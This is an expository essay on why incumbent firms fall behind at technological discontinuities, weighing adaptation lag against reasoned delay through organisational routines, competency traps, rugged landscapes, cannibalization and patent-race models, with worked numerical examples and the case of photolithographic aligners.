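# Incumbent firms at technological discontinuities: do their failures show adaptation lag?

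## What adaptation lag means and how it differs from reasoned delay

A technological discontinuity is a change in technology large enough to alter which skills, products or designs succeed in an industry. Incumbents are firms that already sell the old technology when the new one arrives, and entrants are firms that first appear with the new one. After many discontinuities, entrants took the lead and incumbents shrank or closed. In the most studied cases, the incumbent had the money, the engineers and often a working version of the new technology in its own laboratories, so ignorance or lack of money can hardly explain its losses, though they would explain some others. The best-known examples are Kodak and Polaroid, which both worked on digital imaging while they still made their money from film.

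There are two competing explanations for these failures. One is adaptation lag, in which people in the firms kept doing what had worked under earlier conditions after those conditions had gone. The other is reasoned delay, in which managers weighed the new technology and had fair grounds for waiting or declining, but the decision turned out badly. The two explanations call for different remedies, since a firm that made a reasonable decision may have nothing to fix. They also lead to different expectations about anything else shaped by past success, including an AI model trained on past data.

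In *Inertia and Incentives* (2005), Sarah Kaplan and Rebecca Henderson complained that the literature on incumbent failure was full of plausible and often conflicting hypotheses, with no comprehensive theory to connect them. Their list includes the fear of cannibalization (the loss of a firm's old sales to its own new product), the firm's founding conditions, the thinking of its senior managers, current customers' influence on how it allocates money, and the rigidity of small-scale procedures. Managers could defend some of these as reasons to wait, but others slow a firm down whether or not anyone has a reason to delay.

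### Discontinuities, routines and inertia

Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, define a discontinuity more strictly, as an advance so large that no gain in scale, efficiency or design can make the older technology competitive. They take this definition from Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson's 1986 study of cement, airlines and minicomputers. It is hard to use for judging delay because applying it takes hindsight. In the year a new technology appears, nobody knows whether improvements to the old one will keep pace, so an incumbent that bets they will is not obviously wrong.

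Tushman and Anderson also sorted discontinuities by their effect on incumbents' skills. A competence-enhancing discontinuity builds on know-how that firms in the industry already have, while a competence-destroying one requires new skills and knowledge to develop and make the product. Electronic calculators were competence-destroying. They were reliable enough to need no servicing, and general office-equipment shops could sell them, so the makers of electromechanical calculators lost the value of their sales and service operations as well as their engineering skills.

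EMI invented the CAT scanner, an X-ray machine that builds cross-sectional images of the body, but GE Medical Systems entered later and won the market. Drawing on the economist David Teece, Rothaermel and Hill attribute this to GE's reputation for quality and service in hospital equipment. They call such a reputation a specialized complementary asset, meaning something besides the technology itself that a firm needs to sell it and that a rival cannot easily buy. A firm that owns such an asset can sometimes enter late and lose little, so late entry is not necessarily a mistake.

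A routine is a repeated pattern of work or decision that an organisation carries out without working it out afresh each time. Examples include approving a purchase order and setting the research budget at six percent of spending every year. Both come from *Routines and Other Recurring Action Patterns of Organizations* (Cohen, Burkhart and colleagues, 1996), the record of a workshop at which researchers only partly agreed on what the word meant. They did agree that firms are "highly inertial action repertoires", whose members perceive and respond to current surroundings largely through lessons from earlier action.

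One participant also warned that blaming a firm's slowness on its routines can be circular. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, the economists whose 1982 book made the routine a basic concept, had likened routines to an organisation's DNA, and the comparison tempted later researchers to call any stable feature of a firm a routine. Under that definition, persistent slowness is itself a routine, so citing routines doesn't explain it. The explanation is useful only if someone can identify the particular procedure and show how it affected the firm's response.

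Inertia is the wider term. It covers any tendency of an organisation to change more slowly than its surroundings, even when the organisation has good reasons to wait. Some theorists use a narrower definition. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited III*, which builds on a formal theory by Hannan, Polos and Carroll, defines inertia as persistent resistance to changing an organisation's architectural features. Its main theorem is that selection favours this resistance, so the typical organisation in a cohort becomes more inert as the cohort ages. A second theorem is that selection favours inertia more strongly when people are less able to foresee what a change will bring. If the theorems describe real industries, firms that meet a discontinuity after a long quiet period will tend to be slow to change, and their slowness may have helped them survive until then.

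### Where the idea of lag comes from

Evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection, has a well-developed account of how behaviour can trail behind its conditions. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued that present conditions cannot have produced an organism's design, because selection built that design before the organism met them. They were responding to colleagues who explained what animals and people do by showing that it maximises reproductive success under present conditions. On their account, apart from chance, an organism behaves well today because past selection built a mechanism that solved a recurring problem, and because the present still resembles the past in the respects on which that mechanism depends. The mechanism keeps running even when the present no longer resembles the past in those respects.

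Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, argued that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about the past, including particular features of past environments that lasted long enough to matter. Similarly, anyone who blames a firm's failure on old routines has to show that those routines worked well in some earlier period. A routine that never worked well reflects ordinary incompetence, and its failure after a discontinuity is not evidence of lag.

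Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gave the idea a popular form in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, whose title takes up a phrase from a chapter by Tooby and Cosmides. His main example is taste. Fifty thousand years ago, taste buds directed people to sugar and fat, the scarcest and most critical foods. Calories are now so plentiful in rich countries that they do harm, but taste buds still work the same way. Nobody whose deliberate goal was to spread their genes would eat a cookie unless they were starving. People eat cookies because they are still carrying out an adaptation to near-starvation.

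*Adaptation executors*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, extends the example into something close to a test. If taste buds were trying to maximise fitness, people whose diets had too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. This does not happen, because evolution works too slowly to respond to such a recent change. A maximiser, unlike an executor, therefore changes its behaviour when the payoffs change.

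The analogy with firms has an obvious weak point, because people can't choose to redesign their taste buds, whereas managers can look ahead, rewrite a procedure, sell a division or hire different engineers. The slowness of evolution explains the lag in taste, but it can't explain what happened at Kodak. Anyone who claims that a firm lagged must also explain why people who could have changed the routine didn't. If they left it alone because changing it would have cost more than it brought in, the case is one of reasoned delay.

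### Acting late without lagging

Adaptation lag is the time between the date when switching would have been better than waiting, on the information then available, and the date when behaviour changed. The lag does not start just because switching would have made some money, since waiting could still have been the better choice. Reasoned delay is waiting or declining to switch because, on the information then available, that looked like the better choice.

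An invented case shows how far apart delay and lag can be. In January 1990 an electronic gauge comes on the market, and a maker of mechanical gauges must decide whether to retool for it, at a cost of 30 million dollars. If customers adopt the electronic gauge, a firm that retools at once will earn 80 million from it. A firm that retools two years later, when rivals have taken part of the market, will earn 60 million. If customers stay with mechanical gauges, the retooling earns nothing. Trials by large buyers will settle the matter by January 1992, and the evidence in 1990 puts the chance of adoption at 30 percent. Leaving interest and the old business aside, the expected values in millions are:

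- Retool at once: 0.3 × 80 − 30 = −6
- Wait for the trials: 0.3 × (60 − 30) = 9

Waiting is the better choice because the firm then spends the 30 million only if the trials go well. The managers wait, the trials go well, and they retool in January 1992. The firm makes a profit of 30 million dollars, whereas an immediate switch would have made 50 million. A historian who knows the outcome sees two years of delay and 20 million dollars lost. But the adaptation lag is zero, because switching first became the better choice in January 1992, which is when the firm switched. If it had waited until January 1995, the lag would have been three years.

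With these figures, switching immediately beats waiting only when the chance of adoption is above 60 percent. Between 37.5 and 60 percent, switching immediately would make money on average, but waiting would make more. A historian can most easily mistake reasoned delay for adaptation lag in this range, because documents from the time would show managers turning down a project they had forecast to be profitable.

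If a calculation shows that waiting was the better bet for the gauge maker, it would be the opposite mistake to conclude that the firm waited for that reason. Its managers might have ignored every new product for thirty years and happened to be right this time. Tooby and Cosmides likened the approach they criticised to economics, in which researchers explain behaviour by showing that it matches rational maximisation. They argued that such a match itself needs explaining.

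### Careful reasoning from outdated beliefs

Suppose the figures are the same, except that the evidence available to the firm in 1990 supports a 70 percent chance of adoption. The managers still estimate 30 percent because electronic instruments had always failed in dirty workshops, which was true of an earlier generation of instruments. They calculate correctly from that estimate and decide to wait. On the evidence, retooling at once was worth 26 million and waiting was worth 21 million, so by the definition the firm lagged by two years. The lag came from a wrong estimate rather than from habit, and a better estimate would have changed the decision.

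This case is hard to classify. The belief has the history of an adaptation, since it formed under earlier conditions where it was right, and people carried it into conditions where it was wrong. Tooby and Cosmides held that even planning, which seems to be how people deal with novelty, depends on categories shaped by the past, so people put a new situation into an old class before they deliberate about it. On the other hand, the managers would act differently as soon as they believed differently, and a good memo might persuade them, whereas retraining a factory takes more than a memo.

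Participants in the workshop that Cohen and colleagues reported disagreed over a version of this. Many thought of routines as typically automatic, and one cited a standard psychological test of whether an action is automatic, which is whether people can do it while doing something else that demands attention. Others, whom the report calls the "imperialists", were willing to count deliberate choices as routines too. They observed that young managers learn a method of rational choice at school and in their first jobs, and tend to keep to it for the rest of their careers. If that is right, even the gauge maker's calculation could be a routine, and signs of deliberation in company papers will not distinguish adaptation lag from reasoned delay.

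The phrase "information then available" also doesn't specify who had the information. A salesman may have known in 1990 that the new gauges survived dirty workshops, and the board may never have heard. The delay was a lag if the salesman's knowledge counts as the firm's, but reasoned if only what the board could have known counts, though the reporting procedure that lost the news may itself be an old routine. Since neither reading is clearly wrong, outdated beliefs are best treated as a separate explanation. They can produce lag, but through a different mechanism from fixed routines, and they need a different remedy.

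### Four questions to put to each case

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what the evidence from a firm should look like.

| Question | If fixed routines were the cause | If it was reasoned delay | If outdated beliefs were the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did managers foresee the change? | Perhaps; foresight makes little difference to what the firm does | They saw it as a possibility and had grounds for waiting | They saw the technology and misjudged its effect on customers, costs or profits |
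| Did they invest? | Often, but the money goes through old procedures and achieves little | Little, or in small stakes that keep the choice open, until switching pays | In versions of the technology that fit the old belief |
| Did behaviour respond when incentives changed? | Slowly or hardly at all | Promptly | Promptly to changes the managers recognise, not to those the belief hides |
| Did the same error recur after feedback? | Yes, until someone rebuilds the routine | No, beyond what bad luck would produce | Yes, until the belief gives way; then many decisions change together |

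Evidence that managers foresaw a change is the least useful for distinguishing adaptation lag from reasoned delay. Managers who saw the change coming might have been unable to act, or might have judged that it was too early to act. Such evidence mainly counts against the explanation that they were unaware of the change.

Investment is more informative, as long as we distinguish spending money from using it well. Clark Gilbert made this distinction in 2005, according to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, the business school ESCP's digest of a later study that replicated and extended his work. Resource rigidity is a failure to change what a firm invests in, and routine rigidity is a failure to change the processes that use the investment. A firm that spends nothing on the new technology could fit any column of the table, but one that spends heavily and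 gets poor results has overcome resource rigidity, and its trouble is hard to describe as a decision to wait.

A firm's response to incentives comes closest to the lettuce test. If a rival's entry or a fall in costs makes switching clearly better, and the incumbent then switches at once, its earlier delay looks like a choice. This is hard to judge in practice because incentives seldom change one at a time, and a firm that seems to ignore a price signal may have been responding to something else that left no record.

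Recurrence can only be shown over more than one episode. In the gauge example, adoption has a 30 percent chance, so three in ten sound decisions to wait will look like blunders afterwards, and a single failure is very weak evidence of adaptation lag. If the bets were independent, four such failures in a row would happen only about 0.8 percent of the time (0.3⁴), and managers who were learning would have raised their estimates well before the fourth. Few firms have a record that long, because many that badly misjudge one discontinuity do not survive to meet the next.

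## Models of late response: fixed routines and rational waiting

Two families of models explain late responses by incumbents, starting from opposite assumptions. In one, firms follow routines and change them slowly, or only under pressure. In the other, firms look ahead, calculate correctly and still let an entrant go first. Since both can produce a delay, we can't tell from a late move alone which family describes a given firm. However, each mechanism produces a delay only under certain conditions, and historians can look for those conditions.

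### Selection among routines

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter replaced the textbook profit-maximising firm with one that follows a set of routines. Firms whose routines suit the market earn more and grow, so those routines spread through the industry even if nobody knows why they work. Firms also look for better routines, but in some of the book's simulations a firm starts only when its return on capital falls below an acceptable level. It then looks for routines similar to its own or copies a competitor.

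That trigger is enough to make an incumbent respond late. After an entrant introduces a new technology, the old product usually keeps selling for a while, so the incumbent's returns stay acceptable and it does not start to search. By the time returns have fallen far enough, the entrant may have years of experience. Managers in this firm react to last year's earnings, which were a good enough guide while conditions changed slowly, and do not compare switching with waiting.

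The theorem that selection favours inertia goes back to a 1984 argument by Michael Hannan and John Freeman, which Kelly and Amburgey (1991) lay out as a causal chain. Outsiders want an organisation to perform reliably and to give an acceptable account of how it acts. A health-care provider, for example, has to be able to show that its doctors kept to accepted forms of treatment. To meet these demands year after year, an organisation needs a structure that it can reproduce, which it gets by writing down its goals and standardising its work. But a structure that people reproduce faithfully is also hard to change, and harder still in old and large organisations. Inertia is then a side effect of the reliability that let the organisation survive.

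In the theory, change is also dangerous in itself. Hannan, Polos and Carroll (2002), in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I*, derive that more significant changes to an organisation's architecture have a larger effect on its risk of closing, and that this risk grows the longer the reorganisation lasts.

This second part of the theory weakens the contrast between inertia and reasoned delay, because the risk of reorganising can be a good reason to wait. Suppose that reorganising carries a one-in-three chance of ruin, and that success would raise the firm's value by a third. The firm's expected value after reorganising would be 2/3 × 4/3, or about 89 percent of its present value, so a manager who knew both figures should refuse. The theory explains a lag only where the managers made no such estimate, or where the change was worth its risks and they still did not make it.

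### Competency traps

Learning from experience can also hold a firm back. In 1988, Barbara Levitt and James March described the competency trap, in which a firm gets good results from an inferior procedure and keeps using it, so it never gets enough practice with a better procedure to make the better one worth using.

Suppose an old production method earns 60 a year. A new method would earn 40 in its first year, 55 in its second and 80 a year from then on. Over five years the new method earns 335 and the old one 300. But a firm that tries the new method for a year will compare 40 with 60 and go back, and it will do the same after every later trial. Each comparison is accurate but covers only the first year. Meanwhile, practice may improve the old method, so that the new one starts the next trial further behind.

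The same behaviour can be sensible over a shorter period. The new method earns 175 over three years and the old one earns 180, so a firm that expects its product to last three years should keep the old method. To tell this firm from one in a trap, a historian would need to know whether anyone had estimated earnings for the later years.

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) generalised the point. Exploitation means using and refining what an organisation already knows, and exploration means searching for what it doesn't. The rewards of exploitation come sooner and are more certain, so an organisation that adjusts to its results will drift towards exploitation. March concluded that processes which refine exploitation faster than exploration tend to be effective in the short run but self-destructive in the long run.

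He also simulated an organisation with a set of official beliefs about the world. Members learn these beliefs, and the organisation revises them by learning from members whose beliefs are more accurate. If members conform quickly, they all come to agree before the organisation has learned what the dissenters knew. When the world later changes, members have no differing beliefs to learn from unless newcomers bring them. This is closer to the outdated-beliefs explanation than to the fixed-routines one.

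Experience can also be confusing, which Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, count among the problems that learning has to cope with. The first-year figure of 40 is an example, because it could come from a poor technology or from a good one that the firm has not yet learned to use.

### Rugged landscapes

A firm may also be stuck because its choices depend on one another. Daniel Levinthal's *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997) models this with the NK landscape, a tool from biology. Altenberg's *NK Fitness Landscapes* (1996) defines it for strings of genes, where N is the number of genes and K sets how many other genes each gene interacts with. For firms, N is the number of yes-or-no choices that make up the organisation's form, which gives 2ᴺ possible forms. K is the number of other choices that affect how well each choice works.

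If K is zero, how well each choice works does not depend on the others, so a firm can reach the best form by improving one choice at a time. At K's maximum, N − 1, the effect of each choice depends on all the others. Performance then varies sharply from one form to the next, and the landscape has many local peaks. A local peak is a form that no single change improves, though better forms may exist elsewhere.

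The maker of mechanical gauges can serve as an example with N = 3 and K = 2. It chooses between mechanical and electronic gauges, between making parts and buying them, and between selling through its own service staff and selling through dealers. The performance figures, again invented, are these:

| Gauge | Parts | Sales | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | Make | Own staff | 60 |
| Electronic | Make | Own staff | 45 |
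| Mechanical | Buy | Own staff | 50 |
| Mechanical | Make | Dealers | 52 |
| Electronic | Buy | Own staff | 55 |
| Electronic | Make | Dealers | 48 |
| Mechanical | Buy | Dealers | 40 |
| Electronic | Buy | Dealers | 80 |

The firm starts in the first row, at 60. Changing any one choice lowers it to 45, 50 or 52, and changing any two leaves it at 55 or lower. Changing all three raises it to 80. If managers try one change at a time and keep only improvements, they will try and reverse each change in turn and stay at 60.

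An entrant can do better without being any cleverer. If it happens to start with two of the three new choices, its best single change is to adopt the third, which takes it to 80. If it starts with only one, its best single change leads back to 60. More generally, when Levinthal's model has several peaks, an organisation's form at its founding has a lasting effect on its later form, because the starting point influences which peak it finds.

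Levinthal also compared tightly coupled organisations, whose choices interact strongly, with loosely coupled ones. Tightly coupled organisations failed at high rates when the environment changed, but they were much more likely to survive if they carried out a successful "reorientation", changing many choices together. Loosely coupled organisations needed this less because they could adapt in small steps.

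The model's weak point as an account of real firms is its assumption that managers search mainly nearby. A manager who had the table above would not stay at 60. Even if the firm could change only one thing a year, it could buy its parts first, then go electronic, then move to dealers. It would lose 10 in the first year and 5 in the second, then gain 20 every year after that. If each step took five years, the firm would lose 75 in total and need almost four years at the new peak to earn it back, which some managers might reasonably decline. So a rugged landscape produces lag when managers cannot see the higher peak, or when they see it but keep judging one change at a time. If they see it and the crossing costs too much, they have a reason to stay.

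### Cannibalization

The economic models assume that the firm does see the alternatives. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature, Gilbert (2006) defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between what a firm earns if it invests in research and what it earns if it doesn't. Much of the argument concerns the earnings without investment, which can be large for an incumbent.

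Take an incumbent and a possible entrant with these yearly profits, in millions of dollars, before the cost of research:

| | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody introduces the new product | 10 | 0 |
| Only the incumbent has it | 12 | 0 |
| The entrant has it | 4 | 7 |

If no entrant threatens, the incumbent gains only 2 by innovating, because the 12 replaces the 10 it already had. An entrant would gain 7 from the same product. If the research costs 5 a year, a sensible incumbent declines the project and a sensible entrant takes it up. Economists call this form of cannibalization the replacement effect. It can lead an incumbent to decline even if nobody in the firm is lazy, ignorant or attached to the old product.

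Kenneth Arrow worked out the effect in 1962 for inventions that lower the cost of making an existing product. He compared a monopolist safe from competition with an inventor in a competitive industry who holds a perfect patent. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 60 to make. The monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400, while competitive firms sell at cost and earn nothing. An invention that cuts the cost to 40 raises the monopolist's profit to 900, a gain of 500. The competitive inventor must charge just under the old price of 60, but sells about 40 units at a margin of 20 and gains 800.

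If the invention cuts the cost to 10, a monopolist's best price is 55. That is below the old cost, so the old process no longer limits what the inventor can charge. Arrow called such an innovation drastic. Either firm would earn 2,025 with it, but the monopolist gains 400 less than the competitive inventor because it gives up its old profit of 400.

Arrow's result does not carry over fully to new products. Gilbert cites Greenstein and Ramey's (1998) model, in which an incumbent sells the old and new products side by side, charges keener customers more for the new one, and gains more from it than an entrant could. In the table above, an incumbent that could earn 18 from the two products together would gain 8, compared with the entrant's 7, even without a threat. The replacement effect is safest to assume where the new product makes the old one obsolete.

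### Preemption

If an entrant will bring out the new product unless the incumbent does so first, the incumbent chooses between payoffs of 12 and 4 rather than 12 and 10. Its gain from innovating rises from 2 to 8, while the entrant's gain is still 7. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, explains the principle in terms of contestable sales, meaning profitable sales that shift to whichever firm offers customers more. A firm has a stronger incentive to innovate when it would lose more of these sales by not innovating.

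Richard Gilbert and David Newbery built their 1982 model of preemption on this difference. Two firms compete for a patent on the new product, and the one that spends more on research is certain to get it, as in an auction. The entrant will spend up to 7 and the incumbent up to 8, so the incumbent wins by spending slightly more than 7. In general, the incumbent wins if its monopoly profit with the new product exceeds the two firms' combined profits after entry. Here the monopoly profit is 12 and the combined profits are 4 + 7 = 11.

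An incumbent that preempts pays about 7 and keeps about 5, which is more than the 4 it would get by not preempting but much less than the 10 it had before anyone threatened it. The firm can therefore look as if it has failed even though it made the best choice available.

Gilbert and Newbery also noticed that an incumbent might patent a technology and then leave it unused. Suppose that producing the new product requires a plant costing 3 a year. With the patent, the incumbent would earn 12 − 3 = 9 by using it and 10 by leaving it unused. The patent is still worth 6 to the incumbent, because without it profits would fall from 10 to 4, while an entrant that also had to build the plant would gain only 4. The incumbent therefore outspends the entrant and shelves the technology. In this model, early patents and working prototypes are part of a successful plan, whereas historians of incumbent failure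 often read them as signs that a company had the new technology and could not act on it.

Gilbert lists the strong assumptions behind the prediction that the incumbent wins. One is that an entrant needs this particular patent to enter. If two different patents would each let a rival enter, the incumbent would have to buy both at 7 apiece, spending 14 to protect 8. Another is that the incumbent is a monopolist. In work by John Vickers that Gilbert cites, many firms already compete, and a newcomer will bid more than an incumbent for a small improvement.

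A further assumption is that patents stay with the firm that wins them. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, showed that the incumbent can lose its edge if firms can sell them. If the entrant wins, the two firms earn 11 between them but would earn 12 if one of them held both products, so they have a reason to strike a deal. If they split the extra 1 evenly, the entrant ends up with 7.5 and the incumbent with 4.5. The patent is then worth 7.5 to the entrant and 12 − 4.5 = 7.5 to the incumbent. Because the patent is worth the same to both, the firm that is better at research wins. Competition law might forbid such a deal, though, and the incumbent would then regain its edge.

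### Uncertain research

In the auction, the firm that spends the most is certain to win. In *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, Reinganum (1984) replaced the auction with a race in which spending gives a firm only a chance of winning, as she had in a 1983 article. In equilibrium, the incumbent invests less than the challenger and patents the innovation less than half the time.

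The reason is that an incumbent goes on earning its old profit for as long as nobody succeeds. In this kind of race, each firm has a success rate h, and the probability that it has made the discovery by year t is 1 − e⁻ʰᵗ. The average wait for one firm working alone is 1/h years. At an interest rate of 10 percent, profits of 12, 4 and 7 a year for ever are worth 120, 40 and 70 today. If both firms have the same success rate, and research spending is left aside for the moment, being in the race is worth:

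- to the incumbent: (10 + 120h + 40h) / (0.1 + 2h)
- to the entrant: 70h / (0.1 + 2h)

What a firm gains by making the discovery today is the value of having the product minus the value of still being in the race. For the incumbent this is 120 minus the first expression, and for the entrant 70 minus the second. (Equal research spending would add the same amount to both gains.)

| Success rate h | Average wait for one firm | Incumbent's gain | Entrant's gain |
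|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| 1 | 1 year | 39.0 | 36.7 |

When discovery is likely to take years, the incumbent has less reason than the entrant to hurry, because success would cut short existing profits that could otherwise last for years. When discovery is close, those profits will soon end anyway, and the incumbent has slightly more at stake than the entrant, as in the auction. With these profits and this interest rate, the two firms have equal stakes at a success rate of 0.5.

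Uncertainty therefore restores the incumbent's reluctance only in some cases. Reinganum's result holds most reliably for drastic innovations, where a successful entrant would earn the full 12 and leave the incumbent with nothing. The incumbent's gain is then smaller than the entrant's at every success rate. For innovations that leave the old product some value, like the one in the example, Gilbert reports that with plausible numbers the incumbent can invest at more than twice the entrant's rate. Anyone who explains a firm's delay by Reinganum's argument has to show that the innovation was close to drastic, or that the discovery looked distant at the time.

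Her race also has no memory, since past research does not affect the chance of success today. Models that add memory vary in their results. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes earlier models without uncertainty in which any lead, however small, is enough to keep a rival out. Gilbert also discusses simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski (2003) in which accumulated knowledge raises the chance of success. The follower then spends more to catch up, while the leader can cut its spending and rely on what it already knows, which would look like complacency from outside.

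Reinganum's later *Innovation and Industry Evolution* extends the race to a series of innovations. One firm is the incumbent, the others are challengers, and whoever makes the next discovery becomes the new incumbent. All of them optimise fully, yet leaders soon lose their place. Gilbert notes that the incumbent in this model invests less than each challenger. With five challengers, its chance of keeping the lead at the next innovation is therefore below one in six. An industry can thus lose its leader with every new generation of technology even if no firm makes a mistake.

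### Uncertain demand and the option value of waiting

A firm may also be unsure whether customers will want the new product. Waiting then has an option value, which is the extra expected profit from being able to decide once it knows more. For the gauge maker choosing when to retool, this value came from the chance to save the 30 million if the trials went badly.

That firm lost some profit by being second, but it faced no danger of losing the market altogether. Suppose instead that the incumbent in the profit table faces an entrant and needs a plant costing 3 a year, which it could never resell. There is an even chance that customers will want the new product. If they don't, the incumbent goes on earning 10 from the old one whoever has launched. Leaving out whatever the firms earn before demand is known, the incumbent's expected gains are:

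- Launch now: 0.5 × 8 − 3 = 1
- Wait, then launch only if demand is good: 0.5 × (8 − 3) = 2.5

Waiting is better by 1.5 if the entrant is sure to hold back too. But if the entrant launches first with probability q, the value of waiting falls to 2.5 × (1 − q), and launching at once is better when q is above 60 percent. An incumbent that waits is therefore making a judgement about its rivals as well as its customers, and minutes that record only doubts about demand would omit the judgement about rivals.

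Uncertain demand can explain why incumbents move later than entrants only if the two kinds of firm also differ in some other way. The entrant in this example would expect 0.5 × 7 − 3 = 0.5 from launching now and 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 2 from waiting. It should wait unless the chance of being beaten exceeds 75 percent, so it has even more reason to wait than the incumbent.

The incumbent's old business can create that difference. If a launch disrupted the incumbent's old production and cost it 3 a year whenever the new product failed, launching now would be worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The incumbent would then never go first, while the entrant's calculation would not change. Specialised assets such as GE's service reputation can have a similar effect, because they let the incumbent go second with little loss.

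In more recent models, firms learn about the technology over time. *Strategic experimentation and disruptive technological change* (Schivardi and Schneider, 2008) models an incumbent competing with a startup while both technologies are still improving and neither firm knows which has more potential. In Jaske's Duke University dissertation (2023), an incumbent and a challenger choose when to adopt an innovation of uncertain quality. Adopting early may bring a first-mover advantage, but a firm that waits can learn by watching its rival. In such models, delay should end once firms have learned enough about the technology.

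### Observations that would separate the two families

The models differ most clearly in what makes an incumbent act. Suppose the incumbent earning 10 learns that a rival will be ready to launch in two years. If its managers look ahead, their stake rises from 2 to 8 as soon as they hear the news, though the firm has not yet lost a sale. If the firm follows Nelson and Winter's rule, it does not respond until its profits fall towards 4. A rule tied to past earnings therefore cannot easily explain an incumbent that speeds up when it learns of a competitor. Inaction is less informative, because managers who look ahead would also wait if the project cost more than 8.

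Researchers could also observe an incumbent in a market where it has no old product to protect, such as a country it has never supplied. If cannibalization caused the delay at home, the firm should behave much like an entrant in the new market. If routines caused it, the firm should be slow there too, because it brings its procedures with it. The comparison is imperfect because products and reputations cross borders.

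The two families of models also make different predictions about which incumbents will be slowest. If cannibalization causes delay, the delay should grow with the old profit at stake and shrink when a credible rival appears. If routines cause delay, it should depend on the firm's age, its size and how tightly its choices fit together, even among firms with the same profit at stake. But old, large firms often have the most profit to protect, so a finding that they move late fits both accounts unless the researcher can measure profit separately.

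Another test compares firms' results with their spending. In Reinganum's race, firms that spend the same amount have the same chance of success, and the incumbent loses because it chooses to spend less. If an incumbent matched its rivals' spending on the new technology but repeatedly achieved less, it would not fit that model.

A model can show that a mechanism could produce a delay if its assumptions held, but it cannot supply any of these observations. Gilbert remarks that economists have many models of innovation and need to know which one suits a given market. The choice is hard because the most important quantities usually go unrecorded. If a firm with 8 at stake fails to switch, an economist can suppose that switching would have cost it more than 8, and an organisation theorist can suppose that nobody did the calculation. Both explanations fit the case if there is no record of the cost.

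Estimates from industry data face the same difficulty. Igami (2013) suggests in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* that much of what earlier researchers took for organisational inertia in the disk-drive industry could have been the effect of cannibalization. Laboratory experiments avoid part of the problem because the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows what switching was worth. For real firms, the nearest substitute for that knowledge is internal company records of what people expected, what they spent and what their engineers then built.

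## Photolithography equipment: company records on four changes of design

In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) assembled rare internal company records for the whole photolithographic aligner industry. Chip factories use aligners to print circuit patterns on silicon. The design of these machines changed four times between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s. Each change brought a new leader, even though the underlying technology stayed much the same and the old leader had usually spent heavily on the new kind of machine.

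### What an aligner does

To make a chip, a factory coats a thin disc of silicon, the wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical, the resist. It then shines light through a patterned plate, the mask, so that the light reaches only some of the resist. The factory strips away the exposed parts, and the remaining resist determines where the next step adds material to the wafer or etches it away. The factory may repeat this up to twenty times for one chip, and each layer has to line up precisely with the one before. The aligner positions the mask over the wafer, holds both in place and exposes the resist. Buyers judge it by the smallest feature it can print, by its yield (the share of wafers that come out usable) and by how many wafers it handles in a given time.

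The first commercial aligners held the mask against the wafer. Contact gave a sharp shadow, but particles caught between the two often damaged the mask, and every later image then repeated the defect, as Invention & Technology (1999), a history magazine, explained. The four later designs all avoided contact:

- Proximity aligners hold the mask a small distance above the wafer. Light spreads out in the gap, so the user gives up some sharpness for a better yield.
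- Scanning projection aligners use mirrors to project an image of the mask onto the wafer, scanning across it.
- First-generation steppers project the image through a lens onto one part of the wafer, then step to the next part. How fast they work depends heavily on how the area the lens covers relates to the strength of the light source.
- Second-generation steppers have larger lenses and align the mask afresh at each site. The fit between the lens and the mechanical system becomes the main way to control distortion.

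These designs overlapped in time. Kasper Instruments, a small firm, sold the first aligner with a proximity setting in 1973, and Perkin-Elmer was selling its scanning aligner by 1974. But proximity aligners came into wide use only in the late 1970s, when Canon introduced its own.

All of these machines used visible light, a visible-light alignment system and a mechanical system to hold the mask and wafer, but the way the parts affected one another changed between designs. *The Near Impossibility Of Making A Microchip*, in Invention & Technology, describes a similar problem with an earlier Perkin-Elmer projector built from many lenses. The engineers designed the lenses to pass ultraviolet light for the exposure, then found that too little visible light came through for an operator to align the mask, so they had to add night-vision equipment.

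### Where knowledge of the whole product settles

Henderson and Clark distinguish component knowledge, about each part of a product, from architectural knowledge, about how the parts work together. An innovation can disturb either kind, both or neither, so there are four types of innovation. Most of their examples come from a maker of large ceiling fans.

| | Links between parts stay the same | Links between parts change |
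|---|---|---|
| Basic concepts of the parts stay the same | Incremental: a better blade or a stronger motor | Architectural: a small portable fan |
| Basic concepts of the parts change | Modular: a digital telephone dial in place of an analog one | Radical: central air conditioning |

The portable fan still has a blade, a motor and a control system, all of which the firm knows how to make. But the motor now sits in the room with the blade, and the housing is much lighter, so the parts affect each other in new ways. Henderson and Clark treat the differences between the four types as matters of degree.

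Once an industry has settled on a design, engineers stop reopening its basic choices. Carmakers did not reconsider the gasoline engine with every new model. They worked on better parts, and their knowledge of how the parts fit together settled into the way they organised the work. According to Henderson and Clark, it settles in three places:

- Communication channels. The engineers for the fan's motor and blade report to one supervisor and meet every week, because those two parts affect each other.
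- Information filters. The engineers who design the fan's controls learn that they need to know the motor's torque and power, and can ignore what it is made of.
- Problem-solving strategies. The firm learns that the best way to make a fan quieter is to look at how the motor and housing interact, so its engineers start there each time.

All three are routines, and they save much effort as long as the design stays the same. When the portable fan arrives, the motor and blade engineers keep meeting every week, but they may be discussing the wrong things.

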